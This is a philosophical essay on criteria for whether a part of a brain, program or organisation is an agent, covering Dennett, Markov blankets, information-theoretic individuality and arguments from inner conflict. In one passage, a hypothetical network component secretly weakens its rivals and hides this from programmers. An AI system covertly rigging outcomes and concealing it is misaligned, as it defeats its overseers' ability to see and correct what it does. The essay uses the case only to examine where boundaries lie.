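# How to tell whether a part of a mind or system is an agent in its own right

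## Parts described as agents, and the question of which ones are

People who study minds, software and organisations often explain a complex system by describing its parts as small agents. A neuroscientist may write that one brain region predicts what another will report, and a journalist may write about what the Treasury wants. An agent is a system that acts for the sake of goals, and a subagent is an agent that is part of a larger system. Some of the parts described as agents may well be subagents and others are components doing a job, but people use the same wording for both.

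A subroutine that sorts a list is a very simple example of a part described as an agent. A subroutine is a sequence of program instructions that performs one task. This one compares neighbouring numbers, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats until a full pass needs no swap. An essay on Reducing Suffering, a website on ethics, describes such a routine as a little agent with the "goal" of sorting the array. It treats the routine's inputs as stimuli, its processing as a kind of cognition and its output as behaviour. The essay applies the same scheme to the branches of the US government, organs, cells and even a molecule, which on this reading runs a subroutine for holding atoms together. On this view, humans differ from simpler subroutines only in complexity and sophistication.

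A description that fits a molecule cannot help anyone decide which parts are agents. Suppose a programmer breaks the comparison step in a sorting routine, so that it reports every pair as already in order. The routine then makes one pass, swaps nothing and returns the list unsorted, and no part of it registers a failure. It is hard to point to anything in the code that wanted a sorted list, as the programmer did. An agent would presumably need something more, but philosophers have disagreed for half a century about what that is.

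### Predicting a thing by giving it goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the most permissive answer. It describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one traces the machine's electrical states through the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, one ignores the wiring and assumes that each functional part does what it is for, as a typist does when expecting the bell at the end of the line. From the intentional stance, which is open even to an opponent who cannot follow the program, one works out what the computer is trying to achieve and what information it has, then expects the most rational move. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour one can predict from the intentional stance.

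Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs and desires. The definition requires only that ascribing them yields good predictions, and Dennett expected it to do so where there is reason to think a system well designed and where the other two stances are impractical. By that standard the sorting routine is a poor candidate, since knowing what it is for already tells us what it will return. The chess program does better. But the verdict depends on who is asking: the same machine is an intentional system to its opponent, a design to its programmer and a physical object to whoever repairs it. So the stance shows that treating a part as an agent is useful to somebody, which is some evidence, and leaves open whether the goals belong to the part. (Later researchers have tried to replace the predictor's convenience with a formal measure.)

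### Explaining a mind by dividing it

The habit of finding agents inside a mind has a respectable origin in psychological explanation. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, uses a broken window to illustrate two kinds of explanation. One can explain why the window broke by citing the stone that somebody threw, or why glass shatters in that particular pattern by citing its molecular structure. Psychology has both kinds. A personal explanation cites what the whole person believed and wanted before acting. A subpersonal explanation, a term Dennett coined in 1969, explains a capacity such as depth perception by how the person's parts work together. It describes those parts in psychological words too, as detecting, comparing and guessing.

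Critics object to this practice on two grounds. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call it a mereological fallacy, meaning that it credits a part with something only the whole can have. On their view, it makes no sense to say that a brain believes anything. The second objection is that describing a part this way leaves the person's ability unexplained. A homunculus is a part of a mind described as a small person with a task, and a theorist who explains seeing by a little viewer in the head still has to explain how the viewer sees. In 1961 the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that this leads to a regress only if the inner viewer has the same ability as the person. A theory that posits a team of inner workers, each more specialised and less able than the whole, does explain something.

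Dennett turned this into a method in the 1970s, modeled on the practice of AI programmers. The programmer starts with a problem stated in terms of intelligence, such as getting a computer to understand questions in English, and divides the system into subsystems whose tasks still sound intelligent (evaluators, rememberers, overseers). The programmer then divides each of these into less clever homunculi, and keeps dividing until the remaining ones only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. A theorist who reaches this level and drops the psychological vocabulary has "discharged" the homunculus. Dennett had already argued that anyone who calls an event in the brain a message takes out a loan of intelligence, because something must read the message, and that the theorist repays the loan by explaining the reader away.

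William Lycan named the resulting view homuncular functionalism and made it a theory of what mental states are. Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, describes Lycan's invented example of a face recogniser. A viewpoint locator works out whether a face is in left, right or frontal view, and an analyser codes its features accordingly. A librarian looks for a match in memory and hands the name tag to a public relations officer, who instructs the speech system to say the name. The analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which writes a 0 or a 1 for each square. The scanner contains a light meter, which contains photosensitive chemicals. Lycan held that purposiveness comes in degrees and diminishes at lower levels, so there is no need to say at which step it stops.

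Johnson doubts that the librarian and the light meter belong in a single hierarchy. Molecules make up a cell, and the cell is a further physical thing. But a "carrier of hereditary information" is just a stretch of DNA under another description, and Johnson thinks psychological capacities relate to neurons in the same way. If "the librarian" is one way of describing what many neurons do together, there may be no separate part to assess for agency. Drayson similarly warns that a good subpersonal explanation does not by itself commit anyone to the existence of subpersons, or even to a special class of subpersonal states.

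A more cautious word for such a part is "module", which broadly means a part that performs a function for the larger system, whether or not it is an agent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word a stricter meaning in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules handle one kind of input, run fast and automatically, give the rest of the mind little access to their workings and use hardly any information from outside themselves. For example, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system does not use the measurement. Fodor also expected modules to have a fixed place in the brain, break down in characteristic ways and develop in a regular sequence. None of these features requires goals, so a part could have all of them and still not be an agent, just as a sorting routine is not.

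### Dennett's second thoughts about neurons

Homuncular functionalism suggests that the further down one goes in a system, the less agency one finds, but Dennett came to doubt this. By 1989, in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett doubted that evolved systems are so tidily organized. A designer working from the top identifies the jobs first and then assigns parts to them, leaving none idle or superfluous, whereas natural selection uses whatever parts are available in whatever roles they can play. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, went further and conceded having stopped the regress of homunculi at least one step too early.

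The argument depends on how a system supplies its parts. In a computer, every circuit gets power whether or not it has been useful, and a scheduler allots processing time by queue, so no component risks losing either. Dennett now described neurons as competing for the energy and raw materials they need, with the winners being the cells that network more effectively and gain influence over what the brain does. Silicon itself is not an obstacle. A program whose processes had to compete for processor time might therefore have parts more like neurons than like the components of an ordinary computer, though Dennett does not draw that conclusion there.

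In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett repeated the correction, writing that neurons play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles than the obedient clerks" of the earlier picture. The mindless machinery is still there, one level lower, in the motor proteins and microtubules inside the cell. In the revised picture, a neuron has something of its own to gain or lose, but it isn't clever. Dennett called each one more clueless than a termite or an ant in an interview with Tufts Now (2020).

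Gessell and De Brigard (2018), two of Dennett's former students, think in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* that the change creates a bigger problem than it seems to. In the old picture, a single hierarchy was supposed to connect persons and neurons, so that one could work down from persons or up from neurons. If neurons have concerns of their own, the two routes may not meet. They imagine a network whose function, judged from below, is to predict whether some property P is present. A psychologist working from above divides memory into encoders and retrievers, and P may appear nowhere in that division. It is then unclear whether a brain scan that shows the network becoming active measures a step in remembering or the network's own prediction about P.

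Gessell and De Brigard also collect evidence that neurons are more than simple switches. Neurons exchange signals through direct junctions as well as synapses, release transmitter into the surrounding space to influence whole circuits, pass genetic material to one another and seem to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. This is strong evidence against the on-off model but much weaker evidence of agency, because a component can be intricate and still have no goals. The part of Dennett's case that bears on agency is the competition for resources, where the evidence is thinner and the argument relies heavily on economic language. Still, a single neuron might turn out to be a better candidate for a subagent than the "encoder" to which a psychologist assigns it, and that possibility is enough to undermine the simple rule.

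### How literally to take it

Researchers who use this language disagree about how literally to take it. Some regard inner agents as a useful fiction. Drayson cites the philosopher John Bickle, who holds that neuroscientists use subpersonal psychology to work out where in the brain to look, and no longer need it once they have found the cellular mechanism. Dennett treats the matter as one of degree. He replied to Bennett and Hacker that a part of the brain has only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of what the person has, so nobody is crediting it with real belief.

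Carrie Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, defends taking the words literally. Homuncular functionalists require the parts' abilities to be different from and simpler than the whole's, and the simplification to continue until nothing mental remains. Other sciences have no such rule. A piano string vibrates in part because its molecules vibrate, and planets and atomic nuclei both rotate. Nobody finds this circular, because we know rotation from ordinary life and can use the equations of angular momentum to determine what is rotating.

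Figdor argues that psychology is acquiring equations that can serve the same purpose. In the drift-diffusion model of simple choices, evidence builds up to a threshold, and then the subject responds. The model captures how people make more mistakes when told to hurry. Psychologists built it on human data, and a team led by Shamik Dasgupta later used it to study decisions in fruit flies. Researchers had to test whether it fit the flies, and Figdor sees no reason why they could not do the same for parts of a brain. On this view, Dennett changes the meaning of the words by adding his string of prefixes, and so settles in advance a question that researchers ought to investigate.

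This seems right as an argument against a ban, since nothing in logic prevents a part from having an ability that the whole also has. But it gives no test for agency, because a part could fit the drift-diffusion model exactly and still have no goals. Figdor does not offer it as a test, and expressly denies that neurons are little men. Figdor also grants that a word like "decide" need not keep its meaning when the equations are applied to a new domain.

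We also don't have to take the same attitude to every part. Lycan's librarian is a fiction, as Lycan knew. The players on a football team literally want to win. Neurons fall somewhere in between, and exactly where depends on facts about neurons.

### Being an agent and having a welfare

Whether a part is an agent does not settle whether it is a welfare subject (a being for which things can go well or badly), or vice versa. Dennett separated the two questions from the start, counting the chess computer as an intentional system whatever one thinks about its consciousness or moral standing. In 2008 he likewise described competing neurons as "highly competent agents", but remarked that if they are conscious, then so is athlete's foot.

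Much of the dispute about welfare concerns phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. This differs from what the philosopher Ned Block called access-consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech. Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience, as in pleasure or pain. We can imagine a part that pursues goals without feeling anything, or one that has feelings but no goals. Some philosophers also think that frustrated preferences could matter without any feeling, which is one reason people disagree about whether subroutines can suffer. Resistance to interruption is primarily evidence about a part's goals, even if the part seems to mind being interrupted.

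Philosophers and scientists have proposed five marks of agency, features that are either evidence of agency or conditions for it. The only one that the sorting routine clearly has is a boundary. This is also the natural mark to begin with, because without a boundary there is no definite part to examine.

1. A boundary separates the part from the rest of the system in some principled way.
2. The part has goals of its own, beyond the function that a designer, natural selection or the larger system assigned to it.
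3. It chooses its means flexibly, changing what it does when its actions come to have different results.
4. It has a self-model, a representation of itself as distinct from its surroundings.
5. It maintains itself by keeping up the conditions of its own existence, or it could go on working if cut off from the whole.

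## Drawing a boundary around the part

A chess program usually has one routine that rates positions and another that searches through possible moves. Someone who asks whether "the evaluator" is an agent might mean only the rating routine, which takes a position and returns a number, or both routines together. Together they pick moves, and an opponent can sensibly treat them as trying to win. Tests for goals or flexible choice could have different results for the rating routine and for the pair, so we have to settle which variables, cells or lines of code belong to the part before we test it.

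Sometimes the boundary is obvious. A football player's is the skin, at least for the purpose of deciding who wants to win. But networks in a brain, processes in a computer and factions in a ministry have no such obvious boundary, and the names people give them ("memory", "the planner") already reflect a theory of what they do. Several researchers have therefore tried to find boundaries from a system's behaviour alone.

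### Strong ties inside, weak ties outside

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every minute, while the difference between two rooms shrinks by only 1%. After ten minutes, about a thousandth of the difference between the cubicles remains, compared with about nine-tenths of the difference between the rooms. Over short periods, one can therefore study each room almost as if the others were absent. Over longer periods the rooms affect one another, but mostly through their average temperatures, so one can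 ignore the individual cubicles.

This method works wherever one can measure how strongly things interact, whether they are neurons, employees or software routines. The parts it picks out depend on the time scale, which the user has to choose. Over a few seconds each cubicle is a separate unit, over ten minutes each room is, and over a day the whole building is.

### Markov blankets

A stricter approach uses probability. Call the variables inside the part I, the variables outside it E, and some further set of variables B. B is a Markov blanket for I if

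P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B)

for every value of B. In words, someone who already knows B learns nothing more about the inside by finding out about the outside.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The smallest blanket of a variable consists of its parents (what influences it), its children (what it influences) and its children's other parents. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in the house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, once the alarm has rung, learning that there was no surge makes movement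 more likely.

A chain of three variables shows what the test does. E is a fair coin flip outside some device, a sensor S copies E correctly with probability 0.9, and an inner variable I copies S correctly with probability 0.9. I matches E if both copies are right (0.81) or both are wrong (0.01), so they agree 82% of the time. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. Seeing I leaves h(0.82) ≈ 0.68 bits of uncertainty about E, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), so E and I share about 0.32 bits of information.

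Suppose we also know S. If S is heads, I is heads with probability 0.9 however the coin landed, so E and I share no further information. S is therefore a perfect Markov blanket around I, even though the device is only a relay that nobody would call an agent.

S is no longer a blanket if a side channel lets I read the coin directly. Suppose I reads the coin one time in five and otherwise copies S as before. When S is heads, I is now heads with probability 0.92 if the coin was heads and 0.72 if it was tails, so E and I still share about 0.02 bits after we know S. We can add a variable to the model for the wire that carries the side channel, so that S and the wire together form a blanket, or we can decide that 0.02 bits is close enough to zero. Measurements of a real brain or computer network will rarely give exactly zero, so somebody has to choose a tolerance, which the definition does not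 supply.

### Is the blanket in the model or in the world?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets much more broadly, to separate a system from its environment. His free energy principle holds that systems that persist behave as if they were reducing variational free energy, roughly a measure of how badly their expectations fit what they sense. In this theory, a blanket has sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, through which the system usually influences the outside.

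A 2013 paper by Friston supports this with a simulation of particles that attract and repel one another at short range. Friston took the eight most densely coupled particles as the inside and traced their parents, children and co-parents. The resulting blanket surrounded them like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because only nearby particles interact strongly. They also note that Friston's network left out some of the forces in the simulation, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a very different network.

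"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" mainly objects that Friston and others treat a feature of a statistical model as a feature of the system being modelled. It uses "Pearl blanket" for the statistical tool and "Friston blanket" for a supposed real boundary, and argues that the mathematics of the tool does not establish the boundary. In its example, the knee-jerk reflex, a patient's decision to kick and a doctor's hammer can both make the same spinal neurons fire. In a simple network, the decision's blanket includes the other direct causes of that firing, so it includes the hammer. If blankets were the surfaces of agents, the doctor's hammer would be part of the patient's surface.

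This network could be made more detailed, since the hammer really acts on a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. But adding those steps would move the blanket by changing only the model. Bruineberg and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because the right network depends on the data and the question, and brain scans that average over many thousands of neurons cannot support a model of single ones. Counting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy does not help either. Baltieri and colleagues have shown that even a Watt governor, the spinning regulator that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, can be described as minimising free energy.

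Defenders have replied in several ways. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, denies that there are two kinds of blanket. No whole numbers lie between 1 and 2, and infinitely many real numbers do, yet 1 is the same number in both systems. In the same way, Ramstead argues, a blanket in a static network and a blanket in a system that changes over time are one mathematical object in two settings. Ramstead also takes the theory to be physics rather than metaphysics. On this reading, scientists build models of boundaries and keep those that fit the evidence, without claiming the models are literally true. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, object to the sharp distinction and see a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real.

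These replies defend the use of blankets in science, but Ramstead's gives up the claim that finding a blanket reveals a real boundary. Another defence, *One person's modus ponens* (2022), answers critics who say that some interesting systems lack blankets. It argues that essentially all systems have them as the number of dimensions grows, provided one allows "soft" blankets that are not completely sealed. That may rescue the theory's generality, but it also means that finding a blanket gives us almost no information about what kind of thing we have found.

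In a commentary on the article, Walter Veit and Heather Browning go further than Bruineberg and colleagues. They argue that blankets miss the boundaries that matter to living things, because the theory leaves out what an organism's parts contribute to survival and reproduction. Other commentators object that living things make their own boundaries as part of maintaining themselves. For our purposes, it is enough that a blanket in a well-supported model lets us specify precisely which part we mean.

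### Information carried forward in time

A blanket describes a system at one moment, but a part must also last long enough for us to test it. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. The researchers want a method that could find individuals on another planet with little prior knowledge of what lives there, so their definition does not rely on membranes or reproduction. Most workers in many ant species never reproduce, for example, yet the colony persists and adapts. On their account, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals.

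Let Sₙ and Eₙ be the present states of the system and its environment, and Sₙ₊₁ the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

- *Organismal individuality* is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ).
- *Colonial individuality* is the information that the system's present state adds if one already knows the environment, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ).
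- *Environmental determination* is the information that the environment adds if one already knows the system, I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ).

Three one-bit systems show how these differ. Each is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, and its environment flips a fair coin at every step.

| What the bit does next | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old value | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
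| Copies the coin | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Becomes 1 if its old value and the coin differ, otherwise 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the last case, neither the bit nor the coin predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it. The top row describes an ordinary memory cell that nobody writes to. It gets the highest organismal score a single bit can have, but there is no more reason to call it an agent than there is for the relay, so a high score isn't enough to show that something is an agent.

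To find a boundary with these measures, one adds variables to the system one at a time and checks whether prediction improves. The 2014 version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* gives the example of an animal. Adding its metabolism and behaviour to a description of its motor system helps to predict what it will do, whereas adding a second animal's limbs probably does not. As Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge, the organismal and colonial scores never fall when the system grows. They can level off, but they cannot mark a precise edge without an added penalty for size, and the choice of penalty influences how large the individuals turn out to be. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the theory to simulated species, uses a rule with a stopping point, which requires a score that can fall. Under this rule, an individual predicts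 its own future better than any of its parts do, and any addition makes it less predictable.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for patterns that stretch across both space and time and in which every part makes every other part more probable. For a pattern x and some way of cutting it into pieces x₁ to xₖ, one computes

log [ P(x) / (P(x₁) × … × P(xₖ)) ]

and then takes the lowest value over all possible cuts. If even the lowest value is positive, the pattern holds together however one divides it. The idea fits living things, since half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. It also fits soap bubbles, and Biehl concludes that not every entity is an agent. An agent must also act, perceive and pursue goals, and Biehl's thesis leaves the last of these undefined.

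Biehl includes time in the pattern because it can be unclear whether a structure at one step is the same one that existed earlier. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. When two gliders collide, a method that finds structures separately at each step can fail to determine whether a glider that emerges is one of the originals. Biehl thinks Friston's blankets have the same problem. But Biehl's own measure is impractical for large systems without heavy approximation, because the number of possible cuts grows so fast.

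Two identical programs in the same state have the same contents, so no measure of those contents can tell them apart. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, separates them by disturbing one, which changes that copy's future but need not affect the other. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can have identical histories when left alone and still contain different individuals, so observation alone cannot always identify the individuals in a system. For one simple grid rule, Doubrovinski also proves that a square pattern splits into four separate individuals. The theory still needs to restrict which regions count as candidates, because otherwise the entire grid would trivially be one individual.

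### Bryson's rule for modules

Something can have a good boundary without being an agent, as rooms, relays, memory cells and soap bubbles do. In *Where Should Complexity Go?*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson takes up a more practical question, which is what pieces of an AI system a designer should build as agents and what pieces as modules of a single agent. She answers that pieces which need extensive coordination in real time should usually be modules of one agent. A piece should be its own agent when communicating with the others takes so many resources that the designer needs to minimize it.

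The argument comes from animals, whose behaviour is complicated but whose signals are mostly simple. Bryson suggests four reasons:

1. Animals can attend to only a few things at once, so a signal has to be easy to notice.
2. Detailed instructions need a lot of information to travel both ways. A deer that wanted to direct another's every step would have to know how far that deer can jump and how tired it is.
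3. Perception is unreliable, so signals have to be distinct, which limits how many there can be.
4. Members of a species already share most of their abilities, so a hint is often enough.

Modules on one computer rarely face these limits. They can pass detailed data quickly and reliably, and a central scheme can decide which of them acts. For instance, the modules that move the legs of a six-legged robot work identically but must act at different moments, and Bryson sees little point in having them negotiate. By the same reasoning, a program that computes its answer quickly and returns it reliably, like our sorting routine, can simply be a subroutine.

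Bryson illustrates the method with a simulation of 16 monkey-like agents that need to groom one another and to wander alone. In one version, the agents could detect only each other's locations. In another, an agent that was grooming sent a simple signal, and its partner held still. This required only small additions to each agent's program, and the agents still made the complicated decisions internally. When agents sent the signal earlier, while approaching a partner, they did not spend significantly less time approaching, and they groomed less.

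This is a sensible design rule, and it gives some evidence about systems we did not design. If two regions of a brain exchange detailed signals from moment to moment, it is probably a mistake to treat them as separate agents. But an unattended weather station that reports over a slow, unreliable radio link meets the communication condition and still has no goals. The number of agents may also change over time. Bryson describes systems in which separate agents temporarily join under shared control, for instance to look after one user or room.

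### Redrawing the line

In software, the boundary around a part can disappear or be unclear from the start. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, often copy a short routine into every place that uses it, to save the time needed to call it. A routine with a clear boundary in the source code then becomes several copies in the running program, with no boundaries marked. And if a programmer writes one long block that counts the words in a file and fetches a web page, with the lines for the two jobs mixed together, it is unclear whether the block has one part or two.

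The tests above apply to the variables of a running program, however its text is laid out, so these two puzzles are less serious than they look. If the word count and the web request share no variables, they can be statistically independent even when their lines are thoroughly mixed. Similarly, a copied routine may still affect the rest of the program only through the same few inputs and outputs. But if the compiler has merged the routine's steps with neighbouring ones, there may be no separate part left to judge.

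A harder case is a neural network that chooses actions by a kind of vote. Each output neuron stands for one action, and the network takes the action whose neuron is most active. Suppose one output neuron comes with an algorithm that weakens its competitors and hides this from the programmers. If we draw the boundary around that neuron and its algorithm, the part inside seems determined to win, and it thwarts its rivals' preferences. If we draw the boundary around all the output neurons and the algorithm, we have one system that rigs its own vote, and nobody outside it has lost anything. The wiring is the same either way, and none of the methods above clearly rules out either boundary, since most of them allow parts within parts.

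Drawing the larger boundary does not make the sabotage harmless. A government that silences one of its ministries may act as a unit, but the people in the ministry have still lost. Similarly, if the weakened neurons have preferences, they have them whichever boundary we draw. (How to count parts that overlap in this way is a further problem.) The choice of boundary doesn't settle whether the neurons have preferences, which depends on whether each one pushes for its action or only indicates how good the action looks.

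Before applying the other marks of agency, it helps to write down which variables are inside the boundary, at what grain and over what period, and how much leakage is acceptable. The boundary should then stay the same for every mark. Otherwise it is easy to count the sabotage algorithm as part of the output neuron when asking whether the neuron is flexible, then leave the algorithm out when asking what goals the neuron has.

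## Goals of its own or only a job to do

Nearly every part of a working system has an assigned function, which is what a designer, natural selection or the larger system has made it to do. A spam filter's function is to sort mail. A kidney's is to filter blood, and we call a kidney defective when it does this badly. A goal of the part's own is something inside the part that steers what it does next. A hospital porter has the function of moving patients between wards and also has goals, such as getting home by six, but nobody supposes that a kidney wants clean blood.

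While everything works, a part with a goal of its own behaves the same way as a part with only a function, so watching a part do its job well can't tell us which it is. Researchers disagree about cases as simple as a thermostat. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that some AI researchers count it as an agent, while the philosopher Fred Dretske held that it only behaves like one in some ways.

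### What could make a goal the part's own

Perhaps the part has to represent the goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that steer rational behaviour and combine with other representations. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston Marathon will train, eat well and turn up on the day. If the runner also wants to avoid injury, the two goals combine, and the runner lengthens practice runs more gradually. If the runner then learns that stretching helps to prevent injury, the runner starts to stretch. A mere habit of running every morning would not change in response to that information.

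Combining goals is also different from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows two good routes to a big cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the routes could send the rat straight to the big cheese, so that it misses both small ones. A rat that combines the goals works out a new route that collects all three.

The sorting routine has no represented goal, since it compares and swaps items without any description of a sorted list. The chess program's search, by contrast, picks the moves that its rating routine scores highly. If a programmer replaces the rating routine with one that scores losing moves highly, the same search will pick losing moves. The search and the rating routine together therefore contain something that works like a represented goal, though the rating routine alone does not use its scores for anything.

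But a programmer put that goal there, and Dretske thought that origins matter. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit to the furnace. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) argues that the strip controls the furnace because an engineer wanted a device that responds to temperature and the strip's bending indicates it, while an animal that learns acts as it does because of its own past. A bird that gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly will afterwards avoid wings with that pattern because of what such wings meant for that bird. Dretske did not think natural selection could take the place of learning in this explanation, because it explains why there are individuals with a certain wiring but not why one individual's wiring came to do what it does.

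Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) gives selection a larger role in explaining purpose. Roughly, a trait's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that led to their being copied. By this definition, even reflexes have purposes. The blink reflex has the function of keeping objects out of the eye, and it keeps doing this when its owner is trying to put in a contact lens. So a part can have a purpose that conflicts with its owner's without being anything like an agent. Millikan's theory explains assigned functions well, but explaining goals requires something more.

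Learning is better evidence than selection, although I doubt it is essential.

An exact copy of a trained neural network has learned nothing itself, but it would be odd for only the original to have goals.

The philosopher Samir Okasha looks instead for unity of purpose. *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) argues that biologists can sensibly treat an organism as an agent when its traits all serve one end, such as survival and reproduction. Genes that spread despite harming the organism disrupt this unity. In house mice, a block of genes called the t haplotype impairs the sperm that lack it, so a male that carries it passes it on to far more than half of his offspring. The same test can be applied to parts that do several things. A brain network whose effects on attention, memory and movement all contribute to one result is a better candidate for agency than a network whose effects have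 nothing in common. A sorting routine passes this test too easily, because it only does one thing.

A part can fail to serve the goals of the whole without having goals of its own, though people are often most impressed by such conflicts. A jammed stapler fails to serve the office, but it has no goals. The essay on Reducing Suffering gives the example of an operating system that ends a process before it finishes. Ending it serves the system, but the essay holds that it thwarts the process's own simple goal of running to completion. We can observe only that the process's function no longer suits the system. A part may also have goals that match those of the whole, as a nurse may share all of a hospital's goals.

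An experiment with a language model shows how hard such departures are to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a small maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The model may have had a second goal of getting keys, or it may only have associated keys with progress in mazes. The case for a goal would be stronger if the model planned around obstacles to reach a key it didn't need.

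### Arguing from conflict

In Book IV of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates infers parts of the soul from inner conflict. He starts from the principle that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. A man can stand still while waving his arms only because one part of him rests while another moves. Some thirsty people refuse to drink, so something in them urges them to drink and something else forbids it. Socrates concludes that the soul has at least two parts, appetite and reason. He adds a third, spirit, partly because of Leontius, who longs to look at some corpses, fights the desire, and finally gives in while cursing his own eyes.

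If the principle is true, it shows that two things are at work, but not that either is an agent. A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18 will oppose each other if they share a room. The argument may also produce too many parts. Someone who wants the last of the cake but also wants to leave room for cheese has opposed appetites, yet Plato would be unlikely to split appetite in two because of this.

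Donald Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) gives a more careful argument, using a case from Freud. A man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the way home he worries that it may stick out and hurt someone, so he gets off the tram, goes back and puts the branch back where it was. Davidson supposes that the man also judges that, all things considered, going back is not worth the trouble. His wish to move the branch is a reason for going back. It also causes him to disregard his own principle of doing what he judges best, but it is not a reason for disregarding that principle.

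There is nothing strange about one person's mental state causing another person to do something without being their reason for doing it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you come in to see it, my wish caused your visit but wasn't your reason for it. Davidson proposed that something similar can happen within one mind if it has partly separate divisions. The beliefs and desires in each division support one another, and a boundary runs wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. The divisions can share most of their contents. Davidson expressly denied that each division has to contain a little agent.

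In *Motivated Irrationality* (1984), David Pears describes a subsystem that forms around a wish to believe something, such as a parent's wish to believe that a child isn't taking drugs. The subsystem wants the main system to adopt the belief. It knows that the main system would refuse if it noticed how poor the evidence was, so it keeps that thought from intervening. If such a subsystem exists, it is a subagent, because it has a goal, a view of what another part will do, and a means of influencing that part.

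Mark Johnston's "Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind" (1988) asks why a subsystem would bother to deceive the main system. Whether it acts out of kindness or simply enjoys deceiving, that motive needs explaining. It must also manage the deception without the main system noticing. We tend to reproach self-deceivers for a kind of cowardice, but a main system tricked by another system would be a victim. Johnston proposes instead that anxiety about whether something is true can directly cause the comforting belief. This happens regularly and serves a purpose, much as a plant grows towards the light, but nobody intends it.

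Johnston's account is better for ordinary wishful thinking, because it explains the same facts without a hidden schemer. It would be harder to defend if the parent avoided the truth in inventive ways. Suppose the parent stops going into the child's room, then changes the subject when a neighbour mentions drugs, then finds an excuse to miss a meeting at the school. Something in the parent must be keeping track of where the truth might turn up. But that could still be the whole person, acting on a motive he or she would rather not admit.

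Conflict is therefore good evidence of two agents only if each side can pursue its goal in its own way. Two ministries that block each other's bills are separate agents because each drafts a new bill when the old one fails, anticipates the other's moves and may hide its plans. The heater and the air conditioner do none of this. When a single process weighs both considerations and decides, as with the diner and the cake, it is simpler to say that one agent has two desires.

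### Agents, devices and Bayes' rule

Several researchers have tried to make such judgements by calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on Dennett's distinction between stances. They describe a device directly by how its inputs lead to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is one or the other from its behaviour alone. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, set out the formula, which in simplified notation is

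P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is a weighted average of the probability of the observed actions over many possible goals, allowing for occasional mistakes. M_device is the same kind of average over possible devices. The formula treats agents and devices as equally likely before any actions are observed.

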